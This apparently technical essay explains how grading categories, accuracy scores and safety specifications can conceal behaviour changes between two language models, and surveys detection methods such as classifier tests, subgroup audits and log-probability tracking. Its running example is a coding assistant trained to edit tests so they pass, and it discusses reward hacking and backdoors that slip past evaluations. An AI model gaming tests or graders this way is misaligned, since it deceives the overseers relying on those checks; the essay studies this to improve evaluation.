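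A partition can hide most of the differences between two models even if it was chosen without any knowledge of them. A program that computes a checksum of each text and reports whether it is odd or even is a fixed outcome map. If the checksum behaves like a coin flip for each text, the typical difference between the two models' rates of "odd" is half the Euclidean distance between their distributions over texts. In the earlier example with two outcomes and a million wordings of each, that is about 0.00014. The corresponding KL divergence is about 0.00000004 nats, compared with 0.081 nats for the full distributions. Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz proved an exact version of this result for atomless distributions, which Dai and Feinberg recall. In that case, any grader who chooses among finitely many verdicts at random, even one who ignores the text, can be replaced by a fixed rule that gives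 the same verdict frequencies.

One balanced partition can also hide several shifts at once. If outputs that edit the test, invent citations or insult users all become more likely under P, the partition hides all three increases as long as each cell's total probability stays the same. The same partition can hide shifts in several changed models, because Lyapunov's theorem holds for any finite number of distributions.

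For finitely many texts, the tool is the *Steinitz lemma*, which *A matrix version of the Steinitz lemma* (Bárány, 2023) describes as a classic from 1913. If a list of vectors in d dimensions adds up to zero, some reordering keeps every partial sum within 2d times the length of the longest vector. Here each text's vector has one entry per changed model, equal to the text's probability under that model minus its probability under Q. With five changed models and no entry larger than one in a million, the running totals stay within ten in a million of zero for all five. Any block of consecutive texts in the new order therefore has a probability under each changed model within twenty in a million of its probability under Q.

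These results show that a concealing partition exists for nearly every pair of models, so its existence is a weak objection to any particular evaluation. Anyone would reject the checksum as a measure of behaviour, so the partitions to worry about are those with sensible labels.

### How sensible cells come to hide a shift

Someone who has seen both models can choose cells that hide the shift, and the choice rarely needs to be elaborate. A developer with seven yes-or-no results for the coding assistant can publish only the one that did not change and truthfully report that "correct fixes held steady at 50%."

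Grading rules leave a lot of room for such choices. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from one model's replies to GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Measured accuracy on the same replies rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. This was a small exploratory study of one model on one task, but a developer free to choose the rule afterwards could have reported either number.

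Fixing the partition before seeing the changed model prevents this, as long as the developer also commits to publishing the result and leaves no room for interpretation. Singh's own study shows that the last condition is hard to meet. He preregistered his plan for auditing published claims about compressed models, but one phrase could be read two ways. He first chose the reading that raised the number of claims resting on too few test questions from one to five, and later withdrew that choice.

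Choosing the cells on one half of the replies and measuring on the other half prevents false differences, but the partition can still hide a real one. If each cell has nearly the same probability under both models, the cell frequencies will also be close on fresh replies.

A partition can also hide a shift by accident. "Correct fix or not" is an ordinary measure of a coding assistant, but it hides the shift if training changes only what the assistant does with bugs it can't fix. The rate of correct fixes then stays at 50%, and any increase in edits to the test is matched by an equal total decrease in partial fixes and questions. Choosing the partition before the changed model is trained doesn't prevent this, because the shift is hidden even though nobody adjusted the partition to the models.

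Training against a known partition can also produce a shift that the partition hides. If the coding assistant gets a reward of 1 whenever the test passes, a correct fix and an edit to the test get the same reward. The reward pushes probability into the cell of passing replies without favoring any reply within it. An assistant could reach a 100% pass rate by editing the test every time.

A KL penalty does affect behaviour inside the cell. Under Q, real fixes have probability .50 and test edits .05, and the optimum of KL-penalized training keeps that ratio. As the penalty becomes weaker, the pass rate approaches 100%, edits approach 9% of replies, and the divergence from Q approaches ln(1/.55), or 0.60 nats. Always editing the test would earn the same reward at a divergence of 3.00 nats, so the penalty favors an assistant that mostly writes real fixes. Actual training may still produce far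 more edits, for example if editing a test is easier to learn than repairing a program.

Fixing the partition in advance does not protect against this kind of training, which depends on a fixed target. Evaluating the model with outcomes that played no role in training would help more, as long as nobody then keeps retraining the model until those results look good too.

### Safety specifications as partitions

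*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues that, above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that their AI systems are safe, with evidence strong enough to justify high confidence. This requires a *safety specification*, a precise statement of what counts as acceptable. A specification that classifies a language model's complete texts as acceptable or unacceptable is an outcome map with two cells.

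An incomplete specification puts some harmful texts in the acceptable cell. Suppose the coding assistant's specification requires the test to pass and forbids changes to files outside the project. A reply that edits the test meets both requirements. A developer could then prove that every reply is acceptable even if the assistant edited the test every time. A more rigorous proof would not help, because the gap is in the specification.

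Adding rules to a specification can also make a shift harder to see. With replies grouped as acceptable or unacceptable, the divergence is 0.225 nats if the specification forbids only edits to the test. If it also forbids partial fixes and questions, the divergence falls to zero. The rule that refinement never lowers the divergence still holds, because adding a prohibition moves texts from one cell to the other without splitting either. Recording which rule each reply breaks would split the unacceptable cell and restore the full 0.266 nats.

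The stricter specification still limits harm. Every edit to the test breaks its rules, so any cap on violations also caps edits. Forbidding too much can hide a change and rule out useful behaviour, but some harm has no limit if the specification forbids too little.

### Small divergence and large harm

Even a partition that gives the harmful outcome its own cell can produce a reassuringly small divergence. Suppose a catastrophic reply has a probability of one in a billion under Q and one in ten thousand under P. At a million replies a day, Q would produce about one catastrophe every three years, and P about a hundred every day. Yet the divergence of P from Q over the two outcomes "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" is only 0.001 nats. If the probability of greeting the user with "Hello" also rises from 50% under Q to 60% under P, that change contributes 0.020 nats, about 19 times as much.

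The KL divergence is an average over P's replies, so a rare outcome adds little to it. For the same reason, a KL limit protects poorly against rare events. The total variation distance for the two catastrophe cells is only 0.0001.

The formula also contains no term for how good or bad an outcome is. If the outcome that rises from 5% to 25% were "adds a missing test" instead of "edits the test", the probabilities would be the same, so the divergence would still be 0.266 nats.

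Measuring harm requires assigning a harm value h(y) to each text and averaging it over the model's replies. The averages under P and Q can differ by at most the total variation distance times the range of h. If the worst reply is a million times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, a distance of 0.0001 allows the average harm per reply to rise by the equivalent of up to a hundred ordinary mistakes. If harm has no upper limit, even a tiny divergence doesn't limit the increase.

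### When merging is the right thing to do

Grouping outputs can hide edits to the test, but it also lets evaluators ignore differences that don't matter. The coding assistant's four outcomes discard only the shift from chatty to terse wording. An evaluator who kept that shift would flag a model whenever it learned to write shorter sentences.

A partition is therefore faulty only relative to some view of what matters. If every text in a cell is equally harmful, the outcome frequencies determine the average harm exactly, however much divergence the partition loses. If harm varies within cells, the frequencies give only a range:

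> Σ P(c) · (lowest harm in c) ≤ average harm under P ≤ Σ P(c) · (highest harm in c)

Suppose an edit to the test has harm 1 and everything else has harm 0. The probabilities of the four outcomes then give an average harm of .25. If we know only that half of P's replies are correct fixes, the average harm could be anywhere from 0 to .50. If we know only that the test passes 75% of the time, it could be anywhere from 0 to .75. The question "Does the test pass?" gave a larger divergence than "Is it a correct fix?", but it leaves a wider range of possible average harm. A partition can therefore be better for detecting that the model has changed but worse for judging whether the change is dangerous.

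Some users need only the coarse partition. A company that runs every proposed fix against its own hidden tests and discards the failures may not care how the assistant fails. Zero correctly indicates that the assistant has become no more useful to this company, but the same zero is badly misleading for a company that merges the assistant's changes whenever the visible test passes.

This defence of merging has a practical weakness, because evaluators have to decide what matters before they know what the model will do. For example, they won't add a category for edits to the test until someone has thought of such edits or seen one. Texts that all looked equally harmless when the evaluator grouped them may turn out to include some harmful ones.

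### Compressed models that keep their accuracy

Cancellation has been measured in compressed models. Developers often reduce the cost of running a model by *quantization*, which stores its internal numbers at lower precision, and then report that its accuracy has hardly changed. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared models quantized under six schemes with the originals on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but all except one of the schemes changed many answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These *flips* made up as much as 13.6% of answers.

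Reporting overall accuracy merges the right answers to all the questions into one cell and the wrong answers into another. A finer partition gives each question its own "right" and "wrong" cells. If each model always gives the same answer to a question, the flip rate equals the total variation distance under this finer partition. The flip rate still omits changes from one wrong answer to another, which would add 20–40% to the flip counts on multiple-choice tasks.

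Changes from right answers to wrong ones and from wrong to right nearly cancel, even though random damage might be expected to cause more of the former, since a four-option question has three wrong options. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most probable options, which they measured on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For Llama-2-70B, the gap averaged 0.76 when its answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Small disturbances can reverse a small gap more easily, so wrong answers change more often. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a related finding by Proskurina and colleagues that quantization disproportionately lowers confidence on questions where the original model's confidence was already low.

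In one 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B, 5.0% of the originally correct answers changed and 13.2% of the incorrect ones did. Suppose the original accuracy was 60% and 40% of the changed wrong answers became correct. Then 3.0% of all answers went from right to wrong and 2.1% from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points, while 5.1% of answers switched between right and wrong. The KL divergence between the original and 4-bit models' overall rates of right and wrong answers is only 0.0002 nats.

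Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy may be enough if the model's use is very similar to the benchmark. But when they tested the compressed models on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations judged by GPT-4, models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals. This suggests that the flips were a sign of real damage even though they cancelled out in the accuracy score, but it does not show that they caused the worse conversations.

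The same cancellation affects *perplexity*, a standard measure based on a model's average log-probability for a fixed text. Quantization seemed to add roughly symmetric noise to the log-probabilities of individual tokens, so increases offset decreases in the average. Dutta and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the KL divergence. They measure it from the original model to the compressed one, as a mean per token on fixed answer options, so it does not give an upper bound on changes in outcomes. But it tracked flips closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98 on MMLU.

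Their models date from 2023 and 2024, but Singh finds the same pattern in a much larger collection. He gathered 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original, for models with 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. In 145 of these, the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of the 145 they got different questions right. The median share of flips among the 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, on a test of 198 questions, 17.17% of the answers went from right to wrong and the same share went from wrong to right.

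Newer compression methods cause fewer flips without making accuracy a better guide to them. Singh compared volunteers' compressed versions of 2023 models with later releases from a single vendor:

| | Volunteers' versions | Vendor's releases |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median share of flips | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median change in accuracy | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Ratio | 5.2 | 5.2 |

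The models and tasks in the two groups differ, so the table does not isolate the effect of better compression. Singh also warns that the collection reflects what people chose to publish.

Some of the closest scores come from comparing two compressed versions of the same model. Singh compressed Qwen2.5-7B with two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, and tested both versions on 1,000 GSM8K problems, repeating the comparison with five different samples of the text that the methods use for calibration. The accuracies were 74.3% and 73.7%, but in 17.7% of cases one version was right and the other wrong. In five of the eight combinations of model and test that he examined, changing only the calibration sample reversed which method scored higher.

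### Safety behaviour after training on other tasks

Flips on exam questions are not in themselves a safety problem. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on mathematics or programming, using methods that included supervised training on example solutions and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They then measured how the models' behaviour changed in other areas, including refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness, and willingness to accept correction or shutdown.

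After supervised training, the 60 combinations of model and measure shifted by −26 to +18 percentage points, with an average size of 5 points. There were 28 positive shifts and 30 negative ones. The helpful and harmful changes were about equally large on average, so a single overall safety score would probably have shown little change. Splitting the measures into their components raised the average size of the shifts to 8.8 points and widened the range to −68 to +43, because some changes within a measure had cancelled each other out.

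Reinforcement learning improved task accuracy with much smaller side effects, averaging 1.5 points. Elcock and colleagues classified 47 of the 60 results as equivalent to the original, within a 5-point margin, and only 3 as clearly shifted. All three came from Llama-3.1-8B. Its refusals became harder to bypass and it became less likely to endorse stereotypes, but it answered many more questions about things that don't exist.

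Unlike compression, the training in these experiments was supposed to raise task scores. A mathematics score would also have missed the safety changes for a different reason, because a set of mathematics problems contains no harmful requests. Even the finest partition of the replies could not reveal a change in how the model handles such requests.

Elcock and colleagues also added a KL penalty to supervised training for two of the models. The strongest penalty they tried cut the average shift from 4.7 to 2.3 points, but it reduced beneficial changes along with harmful ones.

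## How to find a shift that a partition conceals

The within-cell remainder measures everything that a partition hides. An evaluator with access to both models' probabilities can estimate the token-level divergence from replies sampled from P, then subtract the outcome-level divergence to get the remainder. For the coding assistant, the estimate from 1,000 replies would have a standard error of about 0.03 nats.

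A report should give the token-level divergence, the outcome-level divergence and the remainder. When the evaluator only checks whether each reply is a correct fix, these are 0.634 nats, zero and 0.634 nats. They show that all of the model's change is within the two cells, but not what the change is. Wording accounts for 0.368 nats of the remainder and the shift from partial fixes and questions to edits to the test accounts for 0.266, but a different split could give the same total.

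Breaking the remainder down by cell helps a little. The divergence inside a cell c is the average log ratio of P's replies in that cell, minus ln [P(c)/Q(c)]. It is 0.37 nats among correct fixes and 0.90 nats among all other replies, which is a reason to examine the other replies first.

A very small remainder would be reassuring, because it would leave little room for a rise in edits to the test. But the remainder is seldom that small for long replies, because small changes of wording add up.

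### Searching inside a cell

The evaluator can train a classifier to tell P's replies from Q's within one cell. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) proposes binary classifiers as a general way to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. The evaluator collects the same number of replies from each model, trains the classifier on some of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the models behave identically within the cell, the expected accuracy is 50%.

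The trained classifier is an outcome map with two outcomes, "looks like P" and "looks like Q", so by the data-processing inequality, the divergence between its labels for P's replies and its labels for Q's is a lower bound on the divergence inside the cell. Among the coding assistant's replies that are not correct fixes, the most accurate classifier labels terse partial fixes and terse edits to the test as P. It gives that label to 81% of P's replies in the cell and 35% of Q's, so its accuracy is 73%. The divergence between the labels is 0.45 nats, half of the true 0.90. Half of P's replies are in this cell, so the remainder is at least 0.22 nats.

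The classifier's accuracy alone also gives lower bounds on the shift. If the classifier is right with probability a, the total variation distance inside the cell is at least 2a − 1, and the KL divergence is at least 2(2a − 1)². If it is 73% accurate on 100 fresh replies from each model, the KL divergence is at least about 0.25 nats, with 95% confidence.

A classifier's probabilities are more informative than its verdicts. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) points out that the odds from an ideal classifier equal the likelihood ratio times a known constant, which is 1 when both samples are the same size. A terse edit to the test has a likelihood ratio of 9 within the cell, so with samples of equal size an ideal classifier would give it a 90% probability of coming from P. The evaluator can therefore estimate likelihood ratios without log-probabilities and read the replies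 with the highest ones.

Failing to find a shift is only weak evidence that there is none, because the classifier may not be powerful enough or the sample may be too small. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that this method is poorly suited to small data sets, because the data used to train the classifier cannot also be used in the test.

### Why the search may find wording first

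A classifier learns whatever separates the two models most easily. In the cell of replies that are not correct fixes, a classifier that uses only wording is right 70% of the time, and so is one that uses only edits to the test. But if the replies are longer and each contains ten independent choices between a terse and a chatty phrase, wording alone gives 94% accuracy. Adding the edits would raise that by less than one percentage point, so training could easily produce a classifier that doesn't use them.

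Sorting replies by likelihood ratio has the same problem. With a hundred choices of wording, chance differences in phrasing give P's log ratios a standard deviation of 6.6 nats, while editing the test rather than making a partial fix raises the log ratio by only 2.0 nats. Many of the highest-ranked replies would therefore just be unusually terse.

The simplest remedy is to give every event that matters its own cell before searching. Once edits to the test have a cell, counting is enough to show the rise from 5% to 25%, and rewording can't hide it. The classifier is then needed only to search for events that nobody listed.

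An evaluator can remove some of the wording before comparing two models' replies. A separate program could rewrite every reply in a uniform style, or list the actions the assistant took and discard the prose. If the program applies the same rule to both models' replies, any difference that remains is real. But the rewriting can also erase the evidence, for example by summarizing an edit to a test as "fixed the failing test".

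### Checking many partitions at once

An evaluator can check a large class of partitions instead of choosing one. The theory behind this comes from research on fairness. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) consider a classifier that accepts black men and white women and rejects everyone else. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, it accepts half of each gender and half of each race. Checking race and gender separately would reveal no disparity, although the classifier rejects every black woman.

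Kearns and colleagues ask for fairness across a class of subgroups, such as all those defined by combinations of attributes. They score each subgroup by multiplying its share of the population by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. A decision rule passes if no subgroup scores above a chosen limit.

Their framework fits the comparison of two models exactly. Toss a fair coin to decide whether P or Q writes each reply. Replies take the place of people, and "P wrote it" takes the place of "accepted". For a set A of replies, the share of the population is [P(A) + Q(A)]/2, and the gap is the distance between one half and P(A)/[P(A) + Q(A)]. Their product is

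> |P(A) − Q(A)| / 4

An audit for subgroup fairness is therefore a search for the event whose probability changed most. For edits to the test, the score is 0.20/4 = 0.05.

Kearns and colleagues prove that one sample is enough for all the subgroups. Estimating every score to within ε requires a sample size roughly proportional to the *VC dimension* of the class divided by ε². The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can divide in every possible way, and it can be small even for an infinite class.

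Suppose an evaluator records twenty yes-or-no features of each reply, such as whether it changes a file or apologizes. Each subset of these features defines an event, which occurs when a reply has every feature in the subset, so there are about a million events. A standard bound shows that about 1,500 replies from each model are enough to estimate the change in one event's probability to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. About 7,000 replies from each model are enough to estimate the changes for all the events at once, with the same margin and confidence.

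Finding the worst event is harder than estimating it. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing a class is equivalent to *weak agnostic learning*, which means finding a rule in the class that predicts the labels better than chance whenever some rule in the class predicts them well enough. Here each reply is labeled with the model that wrote it, so auditing means training a classifier of the kind described above. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm succeeds on every distribution for several simple classes, including combinations of yes-or-no attributes.

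This hardness carries over to arbitrary pairs of distributions over texts, but it concerns the worst case. Nobody has shown that ordinary pairs of language models are hard to audit, and Kearns and colleagues found that simple regression methods worked as auditors on real data about crime in American communities. An evaluator can use similar methods, but a failed search doesn't prove that no event in the class has shifted.

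The auditor must also limit the class of events in advance. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier looks unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it misclassified. Judging the classifier by that group is the same error as choosing cells to fit the sample. An audit can cover a million events defined by chosen features, but not every set of texts. If none of the twenty features detects a changed test file, the audit may miss such changes. A rare catastrophe also barely affects the score, just as it barely affects the total variation distance.

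### Having a language model describe the difference

If a language model can propose features, people don't have to choose them by hand. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) defines the task as finding a statement, such as "is military-related", that is true more often of texts from one distribution than of texts from the other. Each statement, together with a fixed judge that decides whether it is true of a text, defines a partition with two cells. The method searches among partitions that people can understand, which excludes checksums and most sets of texts with a similar likelihood ratio.

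Later systems apply the idea to pairs of language models. *VibeCheck* (2024) looks for qualitative differences, or "vibes", in three rounds with 20 samples each. It then scores the ten best vibes on held-out prompts, partly by how well they identify which model wrote a reply.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) add stricter statistical checks in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They group prompts by topic and collect replies from both models to the same prompts. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and proposes one description of how the models differ. A second language model receives the description and a fresh reply, without being told which model wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the reply matches the behaviour described for one model rather than the other. A description passes if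 the scores distinguish the two models' replies, after a correction that keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below 5%. This costs about $0.09 per description.

To test the system, Pope and colleagues secretly instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. On average, 65% of the prompt groups about other personas led to a description that matched the hidden persona, and every run produced at least one match.

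They also examined a version of Llama 3 8B after a method called ROME had changed ten facts stored in its weights. A conventional test, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token, showed almost no change. On the same collection of prompts about personality and values, 41 of the 135 descriptions passed. The edited model's replies drifted towards Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and on other prompts it described entertainers as political figures. One of the edited facts was about Tirana, the Albanian capital, which probably explains part of the drift. The yes-or-no partition hid these changes, though anyone reading the full replies could have noticed them.

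The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of cells. Pope and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 descriptions passed on the personality prompts, but about 10 of 50 passed when the models had to complete factual sentences about people and other subjects. The altered model left blanks or got facts wrong more often.

A description that passes the test is a useful clue to what changed, but it doesn't establish what changed. Descriptions that combine several differences are more likely to pass, and one can pass because a single clause is right. Here too, differences in wording can obscure differences in behaviour. Rare behaviour is a bigger problem, since something that happens in one reply in a thousand has only a 2% chance of appearing among 20 replies.

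Another approach uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses these features to compare data sets, including model outputs. In the version that *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tests, a third model processes the replies of the two models being compared, and the program selects the features whose activation frequencies differ most. This is close to an audit over a fixed class of partitions, one for each feature. The 2026 paper finds that a simpler method is competitive with this one. The simpler method prompts a language model to list the differences between each pair of replies, then clusters and summarizes the lists.

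### Detecting that a model has changed

All of these methods are for finding what has changed. Customers who use a model through a provider's API may not know whether it has changed at all, because the provider can compress, retrain or replace it without telling them.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare sampled replies from the provider with replies from a reference model. Their test counts the positions at which two replies contain the same token. If replies from the same source match each other more often than they match replies from the other source, the distributions differ. With 25 prompts, ten replies per prompt and at most 50 tokens per reply, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed and watermarked models, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than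 $1 per audit, and 11 failed.

They chose this test over simpler ones partly because comparing only an automatic grader's pass rates can conceal a change. When they compared endpoints on programming problems, some pairs had similar accuracy but produced very different texts. In one pair, both endpoints failed nearly every problem, but one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

Matching tokens by position can also miss differences, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. In effect, the test adds up the squared differences between the two models' token frequencies at each position. Suppose one model writes "Yes." or "No!" with equal probability, and another writes "Yes!" or "No." with equal probability. The two models never produce the same reply, but their token frequencies match at each position, so the test detects no difference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies the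 test to unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, warns that a pass does not certify that a service is genuine.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for changes in one chosen behaviour. A program scores every reply between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity, and the test compares the two models' distributions of scores. It works like a series of bets. The tester starts with a stake of 1, and a small neural network trained on earlier scores bets on how the two models' next scores will differ. If the models have the same distribution of scores, no strategy can make the stake grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check after every batch and stop as soon as the stake reaches 20.

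The test also accepts a tolerance so that it can ignore harmless variation. Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small models in stages. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time with up to 2,000 replies. It needed only about 100 replies to detect that a different model translated better. By design, it can't detect a change that doesn't affect the distribution of scores. Richter and colleagues also warn that it may miss isolated changes such as *backdoors*, which affect replies only after a particular trigger.

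### Reading probabilities instead of sampling them

If a provider returns log-probabilities, a tester can detect much smaller changes. Suppose the probability of a token rises from .50 to .51. The divergence is 0.0002 nats, so a tester who sees only sampled tokens needs about 23,000 of them to reach expected odds of 100 to 1. The token's log-probability rises by 0.02, which a tester can detect with a few requests if the returned values are stable enough. This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because the log-probability is extra information about the model and not a function of the sampled token.

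In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and request one token, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. The log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over ten requests and compares the averages. They tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models. Some versions differed from the original by a single training step.

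*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get similar sensitivity from tokens alone. The method searches for short prompts after which two tokens are almost exactly tied for most probable. With greedy decoding, numerical noise makes the model alternate between the two, and a tiny change in the weights breaks the tie. The method uses the same effect of greedy decoding that made a small shift between "fix" and "edit" look infinite in an earlier example.

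The table gives the cost of a year of hourly checks at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The last column is the probability that the test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The result for tied tokens comes from a wider set of models and changes than the other results do.

| What the test compares | Requests per check | Cost per year | Score |
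|---|---|---|---|
| Matching tokens in sampled replies | 25 prompts, 10 each | $146 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy on each of 100 algebra questions | 100 prompts, 10 each | $332 | 0.88 |
| Log-probabilities of one token | 1 prompt, 10 times | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Tied tokens | 5 prompts, 3 each | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The algebra test compares accuracy question by question, so changes from right to wrong can't cancel out changes from wrong to right.

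These cheap tests have found apparent changes in commercial services. Tracking log-probabilities at 189 endpoints for over four months revealed 37 apparent changes, none of which the providers confirmed. The method based on tied tokens flagged 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days, and one provider's public notes confirmed that it had replaced a model at one of those 8.

Because both methods are so sensitive, they react to new hardware or a single training step as well as to a dangerous modification, and neither shows what changed. They can also miss changes that don't affect the first token, such as a setting that shortens replies. A developer who has just retrained a model already knows that it has changed, but an alarm gives an outside customer good reason to begin the more laborious search for differences in behaviour.

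### Events too rare to sample

Suppose an event has probability p and a tester sees n independent replies. The chance of never seeing the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to .05 gives the highest probability that is still compatible with seeing nothing, at 95% confidence:

> p = 1 − .05^(1/n) ≈ (ln 20)/n ≈ 3/n

If 1,000 replies contain no edit to the test, the rate of such edits could still be as high as 0.3%. Showing that an event is rarer than one in a million takes about three million replies without one. The upper limit after n replies without an event is about 3/n, and it doubles to 6/n if the grader recognizes only half of the events. This limit applies only to prompts like those sampled, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in them.

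A more sophisticated test can't make up for having too few replies. Suppose P behaves exactly like Q except in one reply in 10,000. With 1,000 replies, there is a 90% chance that the difference never appears. The detection rate can therefore exceed the false-alarm rate by at most 10 percentage points, whether the tester uses a classifier, a language model or token matching.

A tester with access to probabilities can measure rarer events by sampling from a model that produces them more often. The tester then weights each reply by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models, as Aichberger and colleagues do in their search for alternative meanings. For example, the tester can use P's replies to estimate how often Q edits the test. Terse edits make up 22.5% of P's replies and have a weight of 1/9, while chatty edits make up 2.5% and have a weight of 1. The weighted total is 5%, Q's true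 rate. The same calculation works for rates far below 1/n, but if the sampling model never produces some forms of the event, the estimate will be too low.

### Without token probabilities

An evaluator who sees only replies can't compute the token-level divergence, and so can't compute the remainder. In the 2025 survey by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned any log-probabilities. Even log-probabilities may not be enough, because the likelihood ratio requires the probability of the same reply under both models, and a service that returns them for its own model's replies may not return them for another model's.

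Most of the search methods still work. The evaluator can count named events, train classifiers inside cells, audit a class of events and ask a language model for descriptions. Each method can show that the models differ and give a lower bound on the divergence. None gives an upper bound on the total hidden change, because a classifier can have 50% accuracy either when the models are identical or when it has failed to learn the difference between them.

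An evaluator can still set upper limits for events that they can name, recognize and count, however much the wording has changed. A developer who has the probabilities can publish the token-level divergence alongside these counts. Outsiders who see only replies cannot confirm that the published figure is not too high, and they can show that it is too low only by finding a larger difference themselves.
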